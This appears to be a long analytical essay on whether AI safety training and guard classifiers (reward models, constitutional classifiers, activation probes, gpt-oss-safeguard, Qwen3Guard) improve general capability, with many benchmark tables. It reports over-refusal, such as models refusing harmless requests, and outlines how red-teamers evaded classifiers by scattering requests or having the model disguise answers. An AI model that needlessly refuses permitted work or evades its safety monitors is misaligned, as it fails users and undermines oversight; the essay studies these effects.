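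The choice of judge can distort all these figures. Measuring over-refusal requires a refusal judge because, as *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out, a harm classifier will pass a needless refusal as safe text.

### Safety and mathematics in reward models

Reward models are more directly involved in training, because their scores determine which answers a model learns to give. If the reward models most accurate on safety were also the most accurate on mathematics, the two skills might be hard to develop separately.

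*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts covering safety, mathematics, factual accuracy and other areas. For most prompts, the reward model scores four responses and must score the only correct one highest, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Researchers still use the benchmark, for example in *Beyond Rubrics* (2026).

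Among the 21 top models that Malik and colleagues list, the rankings for safety and mathematics have a Spearman correlation of about −0.16. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general chatbot model acting as a judge, came first in mathematics with 89.8% and last in safety with 88.1%. Among the 15 models not marked as language-model judges, the correlation is about +0.44. Both groups are too small to distinguish these correlations from chance, and the list leaves out weak models that might have revealed a trend.

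A more informative comparison holds the starting model fixed. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same starting models on two collections of human and AI preferences, Tulu and Skywork. The table shows how accuracy, in per cent, changes from the Tulu to the Skywork version. The first three starting models are successive training stages of one model.

| Starting model | Safety | Mathematics |
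| --- | --- | --- |
| Tulu 8B SFT | 81.1 → 88.0 | 62.3 → 60.7 |
| Tulu 8B DPO | 81.3 → 90.4 | 63.4 → 57.9 |
| Tulu 8B RL | 81.8 → 89.3 | 61.7 → 57.9 |
| Qwen 7B Instruct | 78.4 → 83.6 | 64.5 → 71.6 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 86.7 → 92.0 | 63.9 → 66.7 |

Safety scores were higher in all five cases, by 6.8 points on average. Mathematics scores were lower in three and higher in two, with an average change of −0.2 points. The mathematics section has only 183 prompts, so a four-point difference is about seven prompts and could easily be due to chance. The Skywork collection is also general, so this did not test the effect of safety data specifically. Still, it shows that a reward model can become clearly better at judging safety without becoming consistently better at judging mathematics.

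The safety section has a serious gap, though, because it includes no prompts that a model should answer. Each item has one response that declines the request and three that comply, and declining is always correct, so a reward model that favoured every refusal would get full marks. The first version, *RewardBench* (2024), did include prompts that a model should answer, taken from XSTest. High safety scores on the newer benchmark may therefore partly reflect a tendency to favour refusals, which has no obvious connection with mathematical ability.

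A reward model's score also doesn't reliably predict the quality of the model trained with it. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, higher scores on the first RewardBench correlated with worse results after training. Malik and colleagues trained the same chatbot model with 17 reward models. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 overall on the new benchmark produced about equally good chatbots, but results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different model lineage than the chatbot.

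## Experiments with classifiers placed outside the model

Researchers can test the same model with and without a classifier outside it, which isolates the classifier's effect better than comparing different chatbots does. Anthropic's two papers on constitutional classifiers report detailed experiments of this kind, including how many attacks the classifiers stopped, how many requests they refused and how much computing they used. Neither paper examines whether the work helps AI in general, but both describe the parts of their systems in enough detail to judge where else each part could be useful.

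### From written rules to trained classifiers

Sharma and colleagues wrote two lists of rules for chemical weapons. One covers forbidden topics, such as producing or dispersing the most tightly controlled agents. The other covers permitted topics, including school chemistry, cooking and the safe storage of household chemicals. The permitted list also includes crimes unrelated to chemistry, because this classifier was built only to detect chemical weapons content.

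A version of Claude trained to be helpful but not to refuse then wrote requests on all these topics, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model filtered out accidental refusals. The researchers translated and reworded the examples, and recast some as known types of jailbreak, so the classifiers would learn to recognise the content in any style. They also added a fixed pool of ordinary harmless requests that Anthropic got from a contractor.

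Including examples generated from the permitted list improved robustness to attacks by more than 40%, even though the pool of ordinary requests was used either way. This is probably because a classifier that confuses school chemistry with weapons chemistry needs a high threshold to keep false alarms within the limit, so it misses more attacks. Reducing false alarms and catching attacks are therefore largely the same research problem.

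The input classifier gives its verdict by predicting the next words of a sentence stating whether the request is harmful. The output classifier's running estimate comes from an extra layer. If p_k is the estimate after k tokens and y is the label of the complete answer, training minimises

L = λL_text + Σ_k L_label(y, p_k).

L_label is large when the estimate is confidently wrong. L_text is the usual penalty for predicting the next word badly. It helps keep the classifier from overfitting, and λ sets its weight. During training, the researchers gradually replaced p_k with the highest estimate so far. This matches how the gate works in use, since the system cannot take back a decision to stop an answer. Using the highest estimate from the start can make training unstable, because only one token provides the learning signal.

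### The 2025 results

Sharma and colleagues first built a prototype that put robustness ahead of everything else. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that works on nearly every question in a field. But the prototype would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, too many refusals for a usable product.

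For the second version, the researchers built the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the classifiers guarded. In a test with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, the classifiers cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. In a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Computing costs rose by 23.7%.

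The classifiers block some users more often than average. In a sample of 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, the model itself refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the share they added in general traffic.

The 4.4% figure also comes from a fixed set of attacks, while real attackers adapt. In Anthropic's seven-day public test in February 2025, the system held out for five days. Four participants then got through all eight questions, and Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak.

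### Reading the whole exchange

Further testing revealed two general weaknesses in the 2025 design. Attackers could hide a harmful request from the input classifier by scattering it among harmless material. They could also have the model disguise its answer so that the output classifier, which checked the answer without the question, did not flag it.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request as the model writes. They then counted high-risk vulnerabilities. An attack qualified if it extracted answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Attackers found 13 in 695,000 queries against the older design and 2 in 226,000 against the new one, less than half the rate. With so few cases, the difference could be luck. If the two designs were equally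 strong and the discoveries were independent, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur about one time in four.

The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the pair it replaced. To bring the cost down, the researchers built a cascade, in which a cheap first classifier screens everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to an expensive second one. With c₁ and c₂ for the costs of the two stages and f for the share passed on, the average cost per exchange is

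c₁ + f·c₂.

In the first cascade, c₁ was about a third of c₂ and f was about 10%, so the total compute was roughly 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of that needed to run the second classifier on everything. A false alarm at the first stage uses a little extra compute but doesn't bother the user, so the first classifier can be weak and prone to false alarms.

### Probes on the model's own activations

Most of the remaining cost came from the first stage, and the researchers replaced it with a probe. As a language model reads and writes, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which it normally discards after use. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum z into a probability:

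p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b.

A probe uses activations the model has already computed, so it adds very little computation. For Google's open Gemma 3 models, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

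Two changes to training greatly improved the probe. The researchers averaged its scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word could not trigger an alarm. They also gave most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. Otherwise, the probe would have learned to flag the harmless openings of answers that later turned harmful.

On a set of about 7,000 recorded attacks, the probe performed nearly as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. Combining the two worked better than either alone because they tended to make different mistakes. The final system screens all traffic with the probe, sends about 5.5% of it to the Haiku classifier, and bases its decision on a weighted average of both scores.

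| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries | Share of real traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. Experts working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks in the earlier cascade, which had no probe, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

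The 40-fold reduction in compute is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of any system in the table. Compared with the older design, the reduction is about 29-fold. Part of the reduction comes from a newer base model and faster software. Cunningham and colleagues credit the updated second-stage classifier alone with a threefold reduction. If these effects are independent, the cascade and the probe together account for the remaining factor of about 14.

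The improvement in refusals is also smaller than it first appears. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38% in 2025. But Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic, and the drop from that figure is about a third. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The 2026 paper's clearest achievement is reducing the compute needed for strong protection.

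### Would any of the parts make a model better at something else?

These experiments don't change the guarded model's weights, so any contribution to general AI capability has to come from someone reusing the parts or from the resources those parts save.

The method for turning written rules into training examples is the easiest part to reuse, because nothing in it is specific to harm. The examples themselves are much less useful elsewhere, since they train a classifier to distinguish homework from weapons work.

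The output classifier uses the first part of an answer to predict how the whole answer will turn out. A similar predictor could estimate whether a half-finished proof will succeed, which would help train a model in mathematics. But reinforcement learning has relied on such predictors, called value functions, for decades, so the paper gave capability researchers little that was new.

The cascade also came from general AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite earlier systems that save money by sending easy questions to small models and hard ones to large models. An exchange classifier is just a classifier that takes more text as input.

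*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces probes to a diagnostic technique for finding out what information a model's internal states contain. A probe reads these states while the model's weights stay fixed. The smoothing and weighting methods could help detect any property that appears in only part of a text, such as a mistake in a calculation, which would be a modest contribution to research on grading.

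Cunningham, Peng and colleagues considered giving up this separation in an earlier study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They note that the most direct approach would be to train the main model to classify harm alongside its normal work, but they list side effects on the model's performance among the risks. They instead chose probes and a method that shares most of the main model's computation but retrains a separate copy of its last layers. Developers who worry about damaging a commercial model therefore have a reason to choose designs with little spillover, even if they have no interest in limiting spillover.

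Future work may not keep the classifier separate from the model. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using the classifier's signals to influence which words a model generates, or training models to resist requests to disguise their answers, which would change the models' weights.

More efficient safeguards also free up computing. Cutting the overhead from 23.7% to Anthropic's estimate of about 1% lets the same hardware serve roughly 22% more traffic, though the two figures are for different models. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing in some of the company's recent launches. A company could use the computing it saves to train stronger models. But this only recovers computing that safeguards had been using, so the company would still have slightly less to spare than one with no classifiers.

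### General capability went unmeasured

Neither constitutional-classifier paper tested whether the guarded model got better or worse at unrelated tasks, though both used capability benchmarks for other purposes. Sharma and colleagues used chemistry questions from MMLU and GPQA to measure how many harmless requests the classifiers would block. Cunningham and colleagues used GPQA to measure how much jailbreaks degrade the model's answers. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% and 49% under two kinds of attack.

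The omission hardly matters for the model itself, which external classifiers leave unchanged, but it does matter for the complete system. The classifiers blocked 1.5% of the MMLU chemistry questions and 26.05% of the much harder ones from GPQA. If a model would answer 70% of those GPQA questions correctly without the classifiers, and the blocked questions are no harder or easier than the rest, its score would fall to about 52% with them.

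In this example, a better classifier could recover up to 18 points without any improvement to the model. Someone who saw only the system's scores before and after would record a large gain in scientific ability. But classifier research can raise such a score only to the level of the unguarded model, a limit that ordinary capability research does not have.

### Better models make better guards

Sharma and colleagues attribute the false alarms on GPQA to the classifier's lack of capability, since it may be too weak in advanced chemistry to identify a harmless question. Their experiments support this. They used the same amount of data to train classifiers from models of five sizes in the Claude 3 Sonnet series. Larger classifiers consistently caught more attacks at the same rate of false alarms, and generally blocked fewer chemistry questions at the same level of robustness.

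The classifiers performed best when built from a model that had only been through pretraining, the first stage of training on large amounts of text. Those built from a version already trained to be a harmless assistant did worse, probably because what that version had already learned about harm conflicted with the written rules. The classifiers seem to rely more on general knowledge from pretraining than on safety training.

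Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found further evidence of this dependence. They retrained only the last layer of a large model, and it performed about as well on unfamiliar attacks as a separate model that was trained in full and cost a quarter as much to run as the large one. The retrained layer did worse on data resembling its training examples than other classifiers that did equally well on the unfamiliar attacks. The researchers think the large model helped it handle new attacks.

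Specialised training matters too. The small classifier built from Haiku outperformed the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet when Sonnet had only instructions and 32 examples. OpenAI's two open guard models, gpt-oss-safeguard, show the same effect. They have about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, and they decide whether a text breaks a policy that the user supplies. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (OpenAI, 2025) compares them with the general models they came from. The hardest test required the model to judge a text correctly under several policies at once.

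| Model | Right under every policy |
| --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-20b, before guard training | 32.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, before guard training | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% |
| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |

Training added 11.5 points to the smaller model's score and 13.8 to the larger model's, while the larger model led the smaller by only 0.4 points before training and 2.7 after it. The smaller guard matched GPT-5, a far stronger general model. On two public moderation tests, training added only 2.5 to 4.2 points, so its effect may be largest on policies written in OpenAI's own style.

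These guards are also more general than a constitutional classifier, because a user can change the policy without retraining them. OpenAI suggests using them to find reviews that look fake or posts about cheating in video games. Applying written rules to a text is useful for many office tasks, so research on these guards comes closer to adding general capability than research on a chemical weapons detector does.

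### How much does size matter?

The open Qwen3Guard models come in three sizes, each built from a Qwen3 model. The table shows the average F1 scores in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*. The last column shows scores on a test with prompts in about 40 languages.

| Parameters | English prompts | English answers | Chinese prompts | Prompts in many languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 88.1 | 82.0 | 80.8 | 74.8 |
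| 4 billion | 89.3 | 83.7 | 84.6 | 81.6 |
| 8 billion | 90.0 | 83.9 | 85.1 | 85.0 |

A Qwen3Guard model 13 times larger than the smallest version scores only about two points higher in English, but ten points higher across many languages, where broad knowledge probably matters more. On English prompts, the smallest version outscored Meta's 12-billion-parameter LlamaGuard 4, which scored 75.9. The comparison slightly favors Qwen3Guard, because its score on each dataset comes from whichever of its strict and loose modes did better, while the rival models had only one mode.

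The smallest guard also depends on much larger models. The team labelled training data by having several Qwen models, including one with 235 billion parameters, vote on the labels, and then used a 32-billion-parameter model to correct mistakes. A small guard can therefore benefit from a strong general model through its training data, even if it isn't built from one.

Other studies differ on how much size helps. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for judging the answers and written reasoning of AI models, found that larger guards within a family were consistently better. It also compared two guards built from the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and the one trained on 2.8 million examples beat the one trained on 1.19 million. *UniGuard* (2026), by contrast, found only marginal gains from increasing its guard's size from 0.6 billion parameters to 4 and 8 billion.

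Smaller or older models are sometimes more accurate than larger or newer ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) measured 59.9% accuracy for the 1-billion-parameter version of LlamaGuard 3 and 48.4% for the 8-billion-parameter version. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a study of companion chatbots, trained three models of equal size on the same conversations. The older Llama-Guard-3 reached 73.5% accuracy, compared with 68.3% for Qwen3 and 67.0% for Qwen3Guard.

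Differences in the tests could explain much of this. Many public datasets contain fairly obvious cases, and their labels reflect one group's policy, so a larger model may understand a text better and still be marked wrong because it applies a different standard. Sharma and colleagues tested their classifiers on disguised attacks, using the same rules for training and testing and allowing very few false alarms. Better understanding can help more under those conditions, which are also closer to those of guarding a leading chatbot.

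General progress in AI therefore improves harm classifiers, at least on hard cases, but none of these comparisons shows that harm classifiers improve general AI capability. In each case, the base model was finished before the guard's training began and did not change afterwards.

### Does learning to judge harm improve the guard itself?

The guard is also a language model, and guard training changes its own weights. OpenAI tested how this affected its guards' other abilities, mainly to make sure that they would be safe if someone used them as ordinary chatbots. One test was MMMLU, a version of the MMLU knowledge test in 14 languages. The models can reason at low, medium or high effort before they answer. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after guard training.

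| Reasoning effort | 120-billion-parameter model | 20-billion-parameter model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 74.1 → 78.1 | 67.0 → 72.2 |
| Medium | 79.3 → 79.9 | 73.5 → 75.6 |
| High | 81.3 → 80.9 | 75.7 → 76.8 |

OpenAI describes the guards as performing on par with the original models. That is fair at high effort, but the gains of four and five points at low effort look too large to dismiss. Guard training may have led the models to reason for longer even on the low setting, which would improve their answers without adding to their knowledge. That would explain why the gains shrink at high effort, when both versions reason at length. OpenAI's report doesn't include the length of the reasoning, so this explanation is a guess.

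Other results don't suggest a general improvement. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, accuracy fell from 16.8% to 14.2% for the larger model and rose from 6.7% to 7.2% for the smaller one. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the guards were worse at following the right instruction when two conflict, even though OpenAI had trained them on that skill.

That extra training also makes the gains hard to attribute. OpenAI did not train a third version for the same length of time on a task unrelated to harm, such as sorting customer complaints. If that version had gained as much on MMMLU, the improvement would have come from extra practice at reasoning about rules rather than from training on harm.

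## Experiments that train the model on judgments of harm and refusal

A safety reward, unlike a gate, changes the chatbot's own weights. Several research teams have trained models with such rewards and then tested them on unrelated tasks. Performance in subjects such as mathematics and science mostly stayed about the same or got slightly worse. The models changed more in how readily they answered and in what they offered when they declined.

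### Rule-based rewards

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an early method from OpenAI, meant to replace most of the human rankings of answers that developers used to train reward models for safety. Human rankings were slow to update when the safety policy changed, and annotators filled gaps in their instructions with their own preferences. For example, some favoured answers about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries.

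The method splits a written policy into propositions, which are true-or-false statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". A language model grader estimates the probability that each proposition is true. Rules then rank the combinations of true and false propositions. If the model should refuse a request, a brief apology with a clear refusal ranks highest, a refusal that lectures the user ranks lower, and an answer with forbidden content ranks lowest. If the request is harmless, a full answer ranks highest and a refusal is unacceptable.

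The grader's probabilities, φ₁ to φ_N, go into a score that the researchers add to an ordinary helpfulness reward:

R_total = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + … + w_Nφ_N.

To set the weights w, they had a model write four answers to each prompt, ranging from ideal to unacceptable. For every pair in which answer a should beat answer b, the fitting procedure tries to reduce

max(0, 1 + R_total(b) − R_total(a)),

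which is zero only when a leads by at least one point. Suppose the helpfulness reward gives working malware 2.0 and a polite refusal 0.5. The penalty starts at 1 + 2.0 − 0.5 = 2.5, so the rules have to shift the balance by 2.5 points in favour of the refusal. N is at most 23 for any type of request, and the fit takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

Mu and colleagues trained three versions of a model about the size of GPT-4. One used only helpfulness data, another added safety rankings and model answers from experienced annotators, and the third added the rules and synthetic examples of ideal answers. The table gives the results as percentages. For the first two rows, researchers on the team judged the answers without knowing which version produced them.

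| | Helpfulness only | With human safety data | With rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers free of forbidden content | 93.6 | 100.0 | 97.3 |
| Harmless requests not refused | 98.1 | 84.7 | 97.0 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 75.9 | 75.6 | 74.4 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 38.5 | 39.8 | 38.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 94.0 | 94.4 | 94.1 |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 90.9 | 91.9 | 90.0 |

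The version trained on human data was the safest, but it refused about 15% of harmless requests. An earlier attempt refused every harmless request in the test. Only a third of the harmless prompts in its training data came with a refusal that annotators marked as bad, so the reward model learned to score refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. This happened even though safety examples made up only 1% of the reward model's data. The researchers fixed the problem by adding examples of bad refusals to the data by hand.

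The version trained with rules mostly avoided over-refusal but was somewhat less safe than the version trained with human data. On 790 unsafe requests from WildChat, it avoided forbidden content 96.0% of the time, compared with 99.8% for the version with human data and 69.3% for the one trained only to be helpful.

None of the four capability tests showed a gain from the rules. The MMLU score was 1.5 points lower than with helpfulness data alone, and the reported margins of error make a true gain of more than about one point unlikely. The GPQA result is less informative because the test could have missed a change of five points in either direction. The researchers reported no tests of mathematics or coding.

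### Fewer false alarms take a stronger grader

Mu and colleagues also tried graders of four sizes. The table shows each grader's training compute, its accuracy in judging propositions, and how often the resulting reward ranked a worse answer above the ideal one.

| Training compute (largest = 100%) | Propositions judged correctly | Ranking errors, requests to refuse | Ranking errors, harmless requests |
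| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001% | 43.8% | 5.2% | 32.7% |
| 0.1% | 68.1% | 0.9% | 17.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.8% | 0.6% | 5.4% |
| 100% | 93.6% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

A small grader was good enough to teach a model to refuse, but ranking answers to harmless requests required a much stronger one. Even the largest grader was right only 83% of the time about whether an answer was complete and accurate, its lowest score on any proposition. Chatbots trained with larger graders were about as safe as those trained with smaller ones, but they refused fewer harmless requests.

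The accuracy figures for single propositions can mislead. The smallest grader scored 7.4% on whether an answer contained forbidden content, and the next smallest scored 92.5%. These add up to almost exactly 100%, as would happen if the smallest nearly always output "yes" and the other nearly always output "no".

More recent evidence also links over-refusal to general capability. The developers of the Beam model trained a safety "teacher", a separate model whose behaviour the final model then learns. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), enlarging the teacher from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters with the same data and method cut over-refusal by 48.7%. The larger teacher did slightly worse on harmful requests, so part of the improvement may be due to lower caution. As with harm classifiers, general capability improved the safety work here, which is the reverse of spillover.

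### Rewarding the safe part of an answer

Training a model either to comply or to refuse makes its behaviour depend heavily on how a request is worded. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model trained this way. It fully answered a neutrally worded technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance, but refused to give the same information when the wording was more suspicious.

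OpenAI's replacement, which it used for GPT-5, judges the answer instead of the user's apparent intent. In safe-completion training, the reward for an answer is

r = h × s,

where s is its safety, from 0 for a severe violation of the policy to 1 for full compliance, and h is its helpfulness, also from 0 to 1. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as explaining a refusal or suggesting a safe alternative. OpenAI changed its policy on illegal activity at the same time. The old policy told the model to refuse anything that resembled a request for advice on wrongdoing, whereas the new one forbids answers that would make harm materially easier.

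These scores are invented, but the formula is OpenAI's. The last column shows the reward each answer would get under a simple average.

| Answer | Helpfulness h | Safety s | Reward h × s | Average of h and s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful: working instructions for stealing a car | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Needless refusal: "I can't help" to a harmless chemistry question | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
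| Safe partial answer: a broad overview of how car thieves operate | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.80 |

Multiplying the safety and usefulness scores prevents a harmful answer from earning a high reward just because it is useful, and it gives a needless refusal little reward for being safe. Averaging the scores would give the needless refusal more than two-thirds of the partial answer's reward. A reward based only on a harm classifier would give both of those answers the full score.

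### The controlled pair, and GPT-5 against o3

OpenAI trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, changing only the safety training method between them. Yuan and colleagues tested both on about 9,000 ChatGPT prompts about sensitive topics. A grading model first judged whether each answer was safe, then rated the safe ones for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4.

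The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use requests and about equally safe on harmless and malicious ones. Its helpfulness rose slightly on harmless and dual-use requests, and by more than a point on malicious ones. The scoring scale explains much of that larger rise. A bare refusal gets 1, a refusal that offers safety advice gets 2, and one that suggests useful alternatives can get 3. A model can therefore gain a point or two by refusing more constructively, without any added knowledge.

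Outside reviewers then compared pairs of answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity without seeing OpenAI's policy. They could rate both answers equally helpful, so the helpfulness percentages don't add up to 100.

| Comparison | Model | Answers judged safe | Judged more helpful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Controlled | Refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled | Safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
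| Released models | o3 | 85% | 32% |
| Released models | GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

GPT-5's safety scores in the automated tests were also higher than o3's, by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 points on malicious ones. On 620 separate prompts about biological risks, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

These differences can't all be due to the new reward, because GPT-5 is a more capable model with a different design and different training data. But its lead over o3 in helpfulness was 24 percentage points, almost the same as the 23-point lead in the controlled pair, where neither model had a general advantage. This suggests that GPT-5's greater ability contributed little to the reviewers' preference, but the two comparisons involve different opponents, so the evidence is tentative.

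Yuan and colleagues used their controlled pair only to measure safety and helpfulness on sensitive topics. They report no scores for mathematics, coding or general knowledge, although the pair would have been ideal for measuring capability spillover.

### How a safety reward becomes a helpfulness reward

Reinforcement learning often works by comparing several answers to the same prompt and making the better ones more likely. Suppose a model gives four completely safe answers, with helpfulness scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Because s is 1 for all of them, the rewards under OpenAI's formula equal the helpfulness scores. Training then favours the most helpful answer, and safety has no influence on the choice. This happens more often as the model gets better at avoiding harm.

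Safety may level off early in training. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, trained a small reasoning model with separate rewards for its reasoning and its final answers. In an early version of the experiment, the safety of the final answers levelled off well before the rest of the reward did.

Leaving helpfulness out invites blanket refusal, but developers can choose how much usefulness to reward. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, tested two versions using Jev, a commercial judge that returns probabilities. In the simpler version, the reward on a harmless prompt is

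1 − p_refusal,

where p_refusal is the judge's estimate of the probability that the answer is a refusal. A wrong or badly written answer earns as much as an excellent one, as long as it isn't a refusal. The other version uses

h/4 − p_refusal,

where h is a helpfulness score from 0 to 4. This rewards good answers as well as willing ones, which is also what ordinary chatbot training does. With the second version, the share of harmful test requests that succeeded against an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 28.7% to at most 3.3%.

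The hybrid reward in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* is closer to ordinary training. A general-purpose reward model scores the quality of every answer. The reward can't exceed −10 if the answer or the reasoning is unsafe, or −5 if the answer is a refusal. Otherwise, the reward is the quality score. Kim and Kumar likewise used a general reward model on harmless prompts, and they note that these prompts could instead be mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers. Half of such a project would be capability training, though the project would still count as safety training.

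*When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) describes training a text-and-image model on a reward that combines weighted scores for safety, helpfulness and efficiency, minus a penalty for over-refusal. When the safety reward and the over-refusal penalty had similar weights, the model swung between refusing harmless requests and complying with unsafe ones. The researchers had to weight safety much more heavily.

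Rewards for safety and usefulness overlap but are not interchangeable. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model rewarded for beneficial behaviour improved on alignment tests. Training another model on the same conversations with a general reward for helpfulness and following instructions did not reproduce the improvement.

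### Willingness and ability

A model can become more useful by answering more of the questions it already knows how to answer, or by learning to answer questions it used to get wrong. The first is a gain in willingness and the second a gain in ability. A benchmark score can mix them, because

share of questions answered correctly = share attempted × accuracy on those attempted.

A model that attempts 160 of 200 harmless chemistry questions and gets 120 right scores 60%. If training makes it attempt all 200 with the same 75% accuracy, it gets 150 right and scores 75%. It would also score 75% if it still refused 40 questions but improved enough at chemistry to get 150 of the other 160 right. Only the second gain reflects greater chemistry ability, and researchers can separate the two effects by reporting refusals and accuracy separately, or by using tasks that models rarely refuse, such as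 competition mathematics.

The Qwen Team's experiment is especially useful here because it changed the model's willingness to answer so much. The table shows the results, in per cent, for a 4-billion-parameter model that reasons before it answers. The refusal rate comes from a safety test in which about nine in ten prompts were harmful.

| Test | Before safety training | Safety reward only | Hybrid reward |
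| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusals on the safety test | 6.5 | 95.2 | 6.2 |
| Arena-Hard (chat answers preferred by an AI judge) | 13.7 | 11.7 | 16.6 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 65.6 | 66.3 | 63.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 48.4 | 46.7 | 47.5 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 55.9 | 53.1 | 51.2 |

The model trained only for safety refused almost everything on the safety test, yet its mathematics score hardly changed. The model trained with the hybrid reward refused less often and its chat answers were more popular, but its mathematics, coding and science scores were all lower than before training. The largest change was the 4.7-point drop in science, though the report gives no margins of error. When the models answered without reasoning first, none of these scores changed by more than 1.3 points.

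All the training prompts were harmful requests, so the quality score in the hybrid reward trained the model to respond well to dangerous questions but did not train it in mathematics or code. A hybrid reward applied to a broader set of prompts could have a different effect.

Models can even become more constructive without training. In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) adjusted a Llama model's activations while it wrote, pushing it first towards refusing and then towards suggesting alternatives. The share of harmful requests for which it offered a safe alternative rose from 22.4% to 61.1%, but the share of its suggested alternatives that contained unsafe material also rose, from 8.6% to 18.0%. Its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 74.6% to 74.3%, and its score on harder problems rose only from 31.8% to 32.2%. The weights did not change, so the model could not have learned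 anything new.

This is a reason to be careful with the helpfulness scores in the safe-completion experiments. They measure how willing the model is to help and how it refuses, and either can improve greatly with no change in ability. Mu and colleagues and the Qwen Team also measured ability and found no clear gain.

### Restoring safety in reasoning models

Training a model to reason better can make it less safe. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* that turning on reasoning increased the share of unsafe responses in all four sizes of Qwen3 they tested. They then tried to restore safety in VibeThinker-3B, a small open model built for mathematics and coding.

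A judge graded every response from 1 to 5, with separate scales for harmless and harmful requests. On a harmless request, the reward was (g − 1)/4, where g is the helpfulness grade, so a refusal, graded 1, earned 0 and a fully helpful answer earned 1. On a harmful request, the safety of the final answer made up three-quarters of the reward and the safety of the written reasoning one-quarter. A model that worked out a complete harmful plan in its reasoning but refused in its final answer would earn 0.75.

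The training method was also unusual. At each step, the researchers made 30 copies of the model, added a little random noise to each copy's weights, scored the copies, and moved the original model's weights towards those of the copies that scored best. An extra term pulled the weights back towards their starting values. The training set had only 30 prompts, half of them harmless.

After training, unsafe responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, and accuracy on 200 mathematics problems fell from 93.0% to 92.5%, or one problem. With a more common reinforcement learning algorithm and the same reward, unsafe responses barely changed, at 15.2%, and the model solved ten fewer problems than before training. That run used 1,000 prompts, so the algorithm may not be the only cause of the difference. Still, the same reward can evidently reduce mathematics performance by different amounts depending on how developers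 train with it.

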